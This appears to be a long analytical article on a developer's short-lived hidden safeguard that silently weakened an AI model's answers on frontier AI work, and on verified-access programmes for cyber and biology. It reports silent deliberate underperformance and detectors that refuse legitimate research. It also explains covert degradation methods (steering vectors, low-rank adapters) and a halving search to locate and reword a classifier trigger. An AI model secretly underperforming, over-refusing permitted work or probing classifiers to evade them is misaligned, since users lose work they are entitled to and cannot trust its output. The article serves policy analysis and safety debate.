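Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June said Fable 5's new detectors covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's promise to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered such a request instead. The announcement did not mention frontier AI development, which appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

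Willison (2026) reproduced the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Anthropic had written that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would still answer the request, but less effectively, rather than hand it to another model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

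Protests began within hours. According to Goldman, they came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach, but also from AI safety experts who normally side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, Understanding AI reports. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company apologised and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the passage in the system card on 11 June, then suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of the export controls. The hidden safeguard therefore ran for about three days at most, and nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of it spoiling an experiment. The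 arguments about it concern what such a safeguard would do if a developer kept it.

The reversal did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but wanted the company to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that a company that wants to slow AI development should stop using its own best model for that work and give everyone else access. In his view, Anthropic is doing the opposite, which lets the frontier advance and increases the company's lead.

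Anthropic has given two reasons for the restriction. In the system card, it worries about speeding up other developers whose models would be as risky as its own but might have weaker safeguards. In a statement reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it added that its safeguards keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their AI chips. Both reasons apply equally to an open block, so neither justifies hiding the restriction from users.

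### How to weaken a model unseen

The original passage gave three methods as examples but did not specify which ones Fable 5 used or how strongly. All three affect only flagged requests.

The simplest method is prompt modification, in which the developer's system adds text to the request, or rewrites it, before the model reads it. The system might add an instruction to keep the answer general and leave out implementation details. The user sees only their original request and the reply.

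A steering vector changes the model's activations, the same internal numbers that a probe reads. To make one, researchers typically average the activations over examples that show some behaviour, such as vague answers, and subtract the average over examples that don't. The difference is a list of numbers v, which the system adds as the model runs:

new activations = a + s × v

where a is the original activations and s sets the strength. A small s might make answers slightly less thorough, while a large one can make them incoherent.

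The third method is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, the developer replaces a large table of weights W with W + B × A, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A developer could train this addition to make the model worse at designing training systems, then switch it on whenever the detector fires.

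Section 7.6 of the system card contains the only published evidence of what such changes did to the model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what it calls apparent distress. It tracked these signs in the model's text and activations because it takes seriously the possibility that its models have welfare. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress.

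This also matters to users, because an intervention meant to limit the model's help had damaged its reasoning. A researcher can usually recognise a vague answer, but faulty reasoning may produce a confident answer with a mistake in it. Anthropic checked the launched version for distress, not accuracy, so outsiders don't know whether the weakened answers were only less detailed or sometimes wrong.

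Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the main ones by launch. The model preferred the later, open version but still expressed some concerns. These preferences are relevant to Anthropic's questions about model welfare but are weak evidence about which version harms users more.

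### Misfires on ordinary machine-learning work

The original examples of restricted work were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning accelerators (chips built to run AI models). Each shares most of its methods with ordinary work.

A pretraining pipeline collects text, removes duplicates, filters out junk and converts the rest into tokens. Engineers at a search company or a digital library do most of this too. Distributed training splits a job across many processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs). A university group adapting an open model on eight GPUs may use the same software libraries as a frontier company with tens of thousands, and run into the same errors. If a student pastes in an error log about an unresponsive GPU, it may contain little evidence of the project's size. A detector could look for signs of scale, such as the number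 of chips in a settings file, but engineers at large companies also test their code on a few chips first.

Scientists in other fields also train models. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that Fable 5 would fail people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease when they needed help with the AI itself. Some of these researchers could trigger two detectors. One reader who works on genomic language models (models trained on DNA instead of text) commented on *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, a post by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, that they wouldn't even try Fable.

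The same readers' comments include the most specific public report of a misfire. A detector flagged someone's question about why so few researchers had followed up a little-known 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to divide a task into smaller ones. The question was about the history of an academic idea, far from the training infrastructure or chip design that Anthropic said it was targeting. But the reader doesn't say which detector flagged it, and one report isn't enough to estimate how often misfires happen.

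Anthropic's current help page has a slightly different list of restricted tasks: distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and the development of kernels for "certain non-standard chips". A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, as fast as a particular chip allows. The new kernel restriction fits the company's concern about foreign chips, and most researchers who use common hardware should be able to avoid it. Pretraining pipelines are no longer listed, but Anthropic may still restrict them because both lists only give examples.

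No independent test appears to have measured how often the open detector flags legitimate machine-learning work. The 120-question test in June covered mathematics and computer security but not machine learning. The figures reported for Fable 5.2 in November included separate reductions in cyber and biology blocks, but no figure for frontier AI blocks.

Anthropic's own evidence comes from a sentence about billing in its developer documentation. Anthropic acknowledges there that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the detector, but lists frontier AI among the categories with "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026, and therefore charges for these refusals, as it does in biology. The help page refers instead to low false-positive *rates*. This is a different claim, because a small field can have few false flags in total even if its members meet them constantly.

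### Why a hidden detector is hard to measure

The June tester measured the open detectors with little more than a short program. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the program sorted each result by checking for an error message, which required no judgement. Anyone could have done the same for machine learning with 120 questions about training models.

A hidden detector produces no message to count, so a tester has to infer it from worse answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it weakens 10% of honest machine-learning tasks and cuts the success rate on those from 80% to 60%. The success rate over all tasks then falls only from 80% to 78%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester who compares the weakened model with an unrestricted one needs about

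(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500

attempts with each model. An open detector that flagged the same 10% would show about 12 flags in the first 120 tasks.

The tester would also need the unrestricted Mythos 5, which the public could not use. A tester might instead compare Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8, but a small lead could mean either that a safeguard was active or that Fable 5 wasn't much better at the task. Outsiders therefore could not check Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%.

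### The case for silence

An attacker faces the same difficulty, and Anthropic's argument for silence depends on this. In the statement that Willison reposted, the company says that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic says it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly with "very few false positives". The software vendor Hyrax (2026) quotes a similar statement that Anthropic gave to The Register, in which the company calls a hidden safeguard "harder to probe and work around".

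Suppose a detector flags a 100-line request because of one line. If it shows a notice for every flag, an attacker can submit half of the lines, see whether the notice appears, and keep halving the part that contains the trigger, which finds the line in at most seven tries. The attacker can then reword that line until the notice stops appearing. To resist this, a developer has to block a wide range of requests similar to the dangerous ones, so that a reworded request is still blocked. The safety margin in cybersecurity has the same purpose.

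If the safeguard is hidden, every attempt returns an answer. The attacker has to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, and can't tell from one attempt because a model's answers vary anyway. The developer can then remove much of the margin, and honest users whose requests fell in the removed part get full-strength answers.

This is a serious argument, and Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with it. When the company made the safeguard visible, its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the detectors. In effect, the company accepted the risk of more errors so that users could see them.

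How much protection silence adds depends on the attacker. The rivals Anthropic worries about have many engineers and large budgets, and they knew about the safeguard because the system card disclosed it. They can also measure some results directly, such as the speed of a kernel they asked for. They still can't tell how fast Fable 5's best kernel would have been, so silence would slow them down somewhat. But a doctoral student has the same problem and far less money to spend on comparisons.

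It is also unclear why Anthropic silently weakened answers only for machine-learning research. The biology and cyber detectors flagged much more legitimate work, so narrower detectors that silently weakened answers could have spared many more people from false flags. A likely reason is that silent errors are more dangerous in those fields, where a weakened answer might mislead a doctor or leave a security flaw in place. If so, the number of false flags can't be the only consideration, even by Anthropic's reasoning.

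### The case against silence

The most practical objection is that silent degradation makes experiments unreliable. *AI Waves 13* reports the research platform alphaXiv's argument that a researcher with a failed result can't tell whether the idea, the implementation or the provider was at fault. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to program a new training method and then compares it with a standard one from a well-tested library. If Fable 5 was silently weakened when it wrote the new code, the comparison is biased against the new method. The researcher may abandon a good idea or publish a false negative result that misleads others.

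A silent weakening would affect benchmarks in the same way. A university group that tested Fable 5 on machine-learning tasks could publish the weakened model's score as Fable 5's. Critics raised this worry in June, according to Understanding AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that some researchers feared they had paid for work the model was not really doing.

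Silence also prevents appeals, because users can't contest a flag they don't know about, and the developer receives no reports of its mistakes. The block on "What is protein?" disappeared soon after a journalist noticed it. A similar error by a hidden detector could continue for months. Anthropic could still review a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have to guess from the text which ones were honest.

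A hidden safeguard also affects users whom the detector never flags, because every model sometimes gives a poor answer for no apparent reason. Once people know the safeguard exists, they cannot rule out that a poor answer about machine learning was deliberate. In Interconnects, Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own professional field, and called a model that loses intelligence without notice "categorically misaligned AI". After the reversal, he wrote that the silence had damaged his trust more than a restriction on access would have. He still disliked the restriction, but he could now find out whether it applied to him by testing Fable 5 in his own work.

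Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 0.1% of organisations were affected could not remove this doubt, because no organisation knew whether it was one of them. In *AI Waves 13*, two founders of the AI company Nous Research also objected that 0.1% of everyone is still many people, and that the few affected may be the ones who move the field forward.

AI safety researchers have a further reason to object, because they study whether a model might deliberately underperform while appearing to help. The system card assesses the risk that a misaligned Claude could undermine research at other AI developers. An outside researcher who found Fable 5 doing poor work on a rival's training code in June could not have told whether the model was doing this on its own or because of Anthropic's safeguard.

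Weakening by a hidden detector is harder to discover than weakening in training. A defender of silence could compare the two, since developers already make models worse at some things in training without announcing it each time. But training changes the model for everyone, so a public benchmark can reveal its effects. A hidden detector affects only particular requests, and the people who send them can't rely on anyone else's results.

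### The break-even

These arguments conflict over how to compare a few silent errors with many open ones. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens N honest requests, and an open one that protects equally well wrongly flags k times as many. If a silent error costs S on average and an open error costs O, silence does less harm when

N × S < k × N × O

Dividing both sides by N gives S < k × O. If the open version flags ten times as many honest requests, silent weakening is better only when each silent error does less harm than ten open ones.

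Suppose a user loses five minutes to an open error, reading the notice and trying the weaker model. With most silent errors, the user also loses only five minutes, because the answer is a little thin and they have to ask again. But some silent errors send the user looking for a bug that doesn't exist, which wastes an eight-hour day. The table uses these invented figures, and its result depends almost entirely on how often users lose that day.

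| Silent errors that waste a day | Average cost of a silent error | Silence does less harm if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.75 minutes | 1.95 |
| 1 in 20 | 28.75 minutes | 5.75 |
| 1 in 10 | 52.5 minutes | 10.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 242.5 minutes | 48.5 |

If k is 10, silent weakening is better than an open block in the first two rows and worse in the others. Anthropic has not published a value for k. Its original 0.03% figure was an estimate of all affected traffic, including correct flags, and it has not given a comparable figure for the open detector, so nobody outside the company can tell which side of the break-even point the June safeguard was on.

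General doubt adds a cost that the table leaves out. Let U be the number of honest machine-learning requests that the hidden safeguard never touches, and d the average time users lose on each of them to suspicion, for example by checking the answer against another model. Silence then does less harm only when

N × S + U × d < k × N × O

In the second row, N is 1,000 requests a day and k is 10. Users lose 28,750 minutes a day to silent errors and 50,000 to open ones, so silent weakening does much less harm by this count. But if there are also 100,000 untouched requests a day, the difference of 21,250 minutes is only about 13 seconds per untouched request. If suspicion takes more of users' time than that on average, the open block does less harm.

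Thirteen seconds is very little, and Lambert's reaction suggests that some users would lose much more by giving up the model for this work altogether. But silent weakening isn't the only cause of users' doubt. The genomics researcher who wouldn't try Fable was writing after the reversal, so frequent open blocks can also drive people away before the detector has flagged any of their work.

Open blocks also compare better over time, because users can report their errors. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If reports and retraining achieved the same cut for frontier AI while the silent version stayed unchanged, k would fall from 10 to 1.5, and silent weakening would do more harm than open blocking in every row of the table. Assuming the same cut is optimistic, because the biology detector was extremely broad at first, which left more room to improve than a narrow detector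 has, and much of the cut came from a change in policy.

The calculation suggests weakening answers silently only where a silent error does little harm and is easy to spot, where an open detector would have to be much wider, and where few honest people would worry about being affected. Frontier AI development met the second condition, if Anthropic's account is right. It fell far short of the third, and it probably failed the first because an experiment can run for days before anyone sees that something is wrong.

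### Open failures that nobody notices

An open failure has these advantages only if someone sees it, and programs often call the model with nobody watching. A blocked API request comes back as a successful response that may be empty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers. Anyone who saw only the lower ranking might have concluded that the model was bad at science.

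The same thing can happen inside a research project. Suppose a team uses Fable 5 to mark answers from two versions of its own model, and both versions get 80% right. The first version's answers contain a lot of text about distributed training, so the detector blocks 10% of the requests to mark them. If the team's program treats an empty reply as a fail, and the blocks fall evenly on right and wrong answers, the first version scores 72% and the second 80%, even though they are equally accurate.

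A fallback can be just as easy to miss. According to the developer documentation, when later turns on the API go straight to the fallback model, the responses don't contain the usual switch marker because no model declined those turns. A program that looks only for the marker will wrongly attribute those answers to Fable 5, so it has to check the model name in the response. Automatic fallback can also fail under heavy load. If the weaker model has reached its usage limit, the API returns the original refusal, so a pipeline that worked in a small trial may start to produce empty answers in a full run.

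These cases reduce the advantage of openness. Take the third row of the table, where a silent error costs 52.5 minutes, and suppose that one open error in ten goes unnoticed and costs just as much. The average open error then costs

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 52.5 = 9.75 minutes

and the break-even value of k falls from 10.5 to about 5.4. If k is 10, silence now does less harm, before counting general doubt. A developer that chooses open blocks therefore has to make them hard to miss. OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to be open too, but at first only one of its tools showed a notice.

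An open block leaves a record even if nobody notices it at the time. The team with the false eight-point difference can search its logs, remove the blocked requests and recover the correct score of 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. Visible refusals also let Okonkwo and colleagues report Fable 5's medical accuracy with and without them. Agents' Last Exam could separate the tasks that Fable 5 finished by itself (22.8% passed) from those on which Opus 4.8 took over (17.6%). If the weakening had been silent, it could have reported only a single mixed score.

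### Delayed notice, aggregate counts and audits

A developer could also weaken a response silently and notify the user after a delay. Anthropic already keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days, so it would have the records. If the notice arrived after 30 days, the attacker's seven-step search for the line that triggers the detector would take 210 days instead of a few minutes. The researcher would lose up to a month but could then rerun the affected experiment or correct a paper.

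A patient attacker could get around this by submitting 100 versions on the same day, each with a different line missing, instead of halving the request again and again. After a single wait, they would learn which line mattered. A delay therefore protects best against attacks that need many rounds of adjustment. Shortening it would help both honest users and attackers.

Anthropic could also tell each organisation how many of its requests it had weakened in the past month, without saying which ones. By the company's own estimate, nearly all organisations would see a zero, which would remove most of the general doubt with very little effort. The June estimate could not do so because it covered all customers together. However, an attacker could open an account, send only one kind of request and use the monthly count to learn whether such requests were being weakened. Anthropic could limit the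 counts to established customers, but a new laboratory or a student with a personal account would still not know whether their requests had been weakened.

An outside audit would give the attacker the least information. An auditor with access to Mythos 5 and the flagged requests could compare the full and weakened answers directly, without the thousands of attempts that someone lacking that access would need. It could estimate how many flagged requests were legitimate and how often a weakened answer was wrong rather than just less detailed. It could also test an open detector with equal protection and publish k. This would not be entirely new, since Anthropic already gives external evaluators versions of its models with and without safety training. But an audit would not help a researcher whose experiment had already failed unless the developer later told them that their answers had been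 weakened.

Anthropic's present system could use an audit too. The company publishes no false-positive rate for the frontier AI detector it runs openly, and users can't tell from the notices they see whether a hidden safeguard is also running. An auditor with access to the whole system could measure the false-positive rate and check for hidden safeguards.

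## Whether verified access repairs the damage

An audit could show how often a detector stops honest people by mistake, but it would not help the penetration tester or the drug chemist whose work the detector is designed to block. Developers offer these users verified access. The developer checks who an applicant is and what work they do, then loosens the detectors for that field on their account. In return, the applicant usually accepts monitoring and a list of uses that stay forbidden.

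### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026. Until October, the program had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Verified defenders therefore faced fewer blocks on these weaker models during the months when Fable 5's detectors drew the most complaints, but they could use the strongest model only if they had a place in a smaller scheme such as Project Glasswing.

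Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered three tiers, which now include Mythos 5.2. They do not include Fable, but Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so a verified user can switch to Mythos without losing anything.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
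| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence such as a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the top tier.

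Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks" on permitted work. Loosening a detector does not prevent refusals that come from the model.

When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's detector in August, it promised biologists trusted access but did not yet offer it. It has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". The program presumably allows at least some work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, since Anthropic withheld those subjects from Fable 5 and said it would open them through trusted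 access.

How much a scientist gains from verified access depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Verification would therefore add less than one percentage point for a researcher whose work resembles that test. A protein designer has more to gain. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing new proteins that bind to a target, and Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2. The older Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, so most of the benefit for this work may come from removing the detector rather than from using the strongest model.

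### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has a similar structure. In May 2026, The Decoder described three levels: the public model with its usual restrictions, GPT-5.5 with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised penetration testing. According to IT Brief, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive on security requests, so this level addresses refusals by the model itself as well as blocks by the filter. Some safeguards remain against requests that could cause real-world harm. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, which may have different terms.

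Individuals can verify themselves on a website, while companies apply through their OpenAI representative, as Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* explains.

In the life sciences, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for legitimate biological work after they describe themselves and their proposed uses. A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is for frontier research. At launch it was available only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* adds a route for academic laboratories at US universities. OpenAI also pays for access for trusted developers who build biodefence tools,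 such as early outbreak detection systems.

Neither company's terms for these programmes says how many applied or what share were approved. The closest information is Anthropic's remark that Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

### What identity adds to the text

The main argument for verification is that it provides information about the user that the request can't contain. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of a critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers something safer, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For a verified user, it builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. The request is the same in both cases, so no detector could choose between these responses from the text alone.

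Weidener et al. and Campbell et al. both found that typing credentials into the prompt is no substitute for verified access. Verification ties the claim to an account that somebody has checked, rather than to a prompt where anyone can write anything.

A small calculation shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests for exploits comes from an attacker, that half of the honest requests come from people who get verified, and that 1 attacker in 1,000 gets through the checks. (The numbers are invented.) Of every 100 requests, verified users send 49.5 honest ones and 0.001 harmful ones, so the chance that a verified request is harmful is

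0.001 ÷ (49.5 + 0.001) ≈ 1 in 49,500

If a missed misuse is a thousand times as bad as a false block, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse. Under that rule, the developer answers verified users and blocks everyone else. But if 1 attacker in 10 can pass verification, the chance that a verified user's request is misuse rises to about 1 in 500, and the developer should block verified users too. The case for verified access therefore depends much more on how few attackers pass than on how many honest people do.

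By the same numbers, honest people who stay unverified are worse off. They now share the public model with nearly all of the attackers, and the chance that a request to it is harmful doubles from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 50. A developer following the rule would have more reason to keep the public detector strict after opening a programme than before. It would also hear fewer complaints, because the professionals with the most to complain about would have left the public model. So far this hasn't happened at Anthropic, where Fable 5.2 came out after the October expansion and had far fewer blocks than its predecessor.

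### Who gets in

Everyday secure coding needs no approval. Open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters (who are paid for reporting flaws) and independent researchers can get Defense Access on a paid Claude plan. The engineer who wanted to know whether a published exploit would work against the company's own services could probably use Defense Access, since it covers validating vulnerabilities. But a freelancer who writes new exploits can't get Red Team Access, however well known they are, because only organisations qualify.

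Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so security consultants need a separate approval for each service they offer clients. In the managed services that Anthropic accepts, the firm's staff run the model and the client sees only the finished report or patch. A small clinic with no security team could benefit from Mythos through such a service without applying for anything.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, so a product that returns only patches or alerts can safely reach many more people. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for groups securing open-source software. Fixed products are a sensible way to reach people whom verification misses, although they won't answer an incident responder's unusual question. The approach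 would be harder to copy in biology, where the finished output, such as the design of a modified virus, may itself be dangerous.

The life science programmes are narrower. Anthropic's is for professionals, which leaves out patients and most students. A student in an approved laboratory might get access through the laboratory, but one studying alone would not. OpenAI says its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is separate from ChatGPT Edu, the subscription universities buy for their students. A virologist at a university in Brazil or Kenya can't use the academic plan.

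An applicant's country also matters in cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable for a company worried about state weapons programmes, but they mean it may turn down an honest defender because of a government the defender doesn't control.

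### Delay, cost and records

Two days is a short wait for a planned project, and approval can be faster. One security researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, though that was in the programme's first weeks. But two days is a long time during an intrusion; Hugging Face's staff finished their analysis of the July attack within hours once they had a model that would do it. Verification helps in an emergency only if the team applied beforehand, and small organisations that have never suffered an attack are the least likely to have done so.

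Anthropic reduces the effect of the delay by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, and by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In Anthropic's developer console, an approved team can still lose access if its organisation exceeds the limit of 75 Red Team places. Every administrator takes up a place, and an organisation over the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

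The cost is modest for a company but less so for a volunteer. Anthropic charges at least $8 for every million tokens that Mythos 5.2 reads and $40 for every million it writes. An agent session that reads five million tokens and writes 200,000 would therefore cost at least $48.

Privacy is a larger obstacle for some. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and the cyber programme normally requires that people be able to review exchanges that automated monitors flag. Fable users are already subject to such retention, but it may rule the programme out for a hospital or drug company that has not so far let any outside firm store its data. Hugging Face avoided the problem by running an open model on its own machines.

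Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. As of early December it was not yet generally available. Until it is, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption within the cyber programme for internal use. Individuals have no such option and must also hand over an identity document, which some security researchers who work under pseudonyms will refuse to do.

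### The developer as judge

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access makes AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that fails verification, or waits months for it, may now lose customers to one that passed.

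In biology, the company that decides who gets verified access may also compete with the applicants. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations and the company's own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A start-up working on the same disease would have to describe its business to Anthropic to get full use of the model. There is no public sign that Anthropic has treated a rival unfairly, but it has an interest in the access decision that a university biosafety committee would not have.

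Publishing criteria, as both developers do, partly answers the objection. Anthropic's cyber criteria rely heavily on outside bodies, such as those behind testing accreditations and the CVE catalogue, so institutions that existed before the programme make many of the judgements. OpenAI keeps more discretion. *Request access* lists "beneficial use" among the principles for GPT-Rosalind and warns that OpenAI may be unable to admit everyone for now. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw cyber access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An appeal to someone outside the company would answer the objection better than more detailed criteria.

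### Insiders and stolen accounts

Verification makes approved accounts worth stealing, and the developers' main response is account security. Anthropic's Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting such keys in this tier and will require logins that resist phishing. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. OpenAI requires individual users of its most cyber-focused models to turn on Advanced Account Security. For organisations, both companies accept a statement that the controls are in place, so a careless organisation could pass without them.

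Verified access does not stop an approved person who means harm. The scientists whom Anthropic banned for apparently hiding the purpose of their research would probably have passed a check of their profession, and only their location or their pattern of requests could have given them away. The best reason for Anthropic to insist on keeping records is that knowing who users are makes misuse easier to trace afterwards, even where it fails to prevent it. Tracing helps a good deal against a penetration tester with a career to lose, but little against a government laboratory or a pathogen that has already spread.

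### Errors that need a better detector

Verification suits blocks that the developer intended. If the block was a mistake, the developer should have to correct it, rather than the user having to prove who they are.

| Blocked request | Did the policy intend the block? | Would verification help? |
|---|---|---|
| A testing firm's exploit for an authorised test | Yes | Yes, through Red Team Access |
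| A drug company's new molecule | Yes | Probably, through the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| A freelancer's new exploit | Yes | No, because only organisations can get that tier |
| A patient's question about a blood test | No | No |
| A student's error log from a small training run | No | No, because neither programme is for machine learning |

Even a harmless user who could qualify may not find applying worth the trouble. If an application takes an hour and each block wastes five minutes, applying saves time only if the user expects more than 12 blocks. A toxicologist reaches that number in a day or two. Someone who is blocked once a month would need a year, and will sensibly put up with the weaker model instead. Verification can therefore help the few professions that lose the most, but the occasional false flags that affect everyone else will become rarer only when the detectors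 improve.

People in neighbouring fields are the worst fit for the programmes. Rob Patro, who wanted salmon ported to another programming language, might well qualify as a life scientist, but he needed help with programming, and a contractor doing the same job would have no biological credentials to show. The cyber programme would not have helped either of them, because it leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards on in every tier. A hospital's security team could have the same problem investigating malware on a DNA sequencer. Defense Access would let them analyse the malware, but the biology detector would still screen the sequencer's files.
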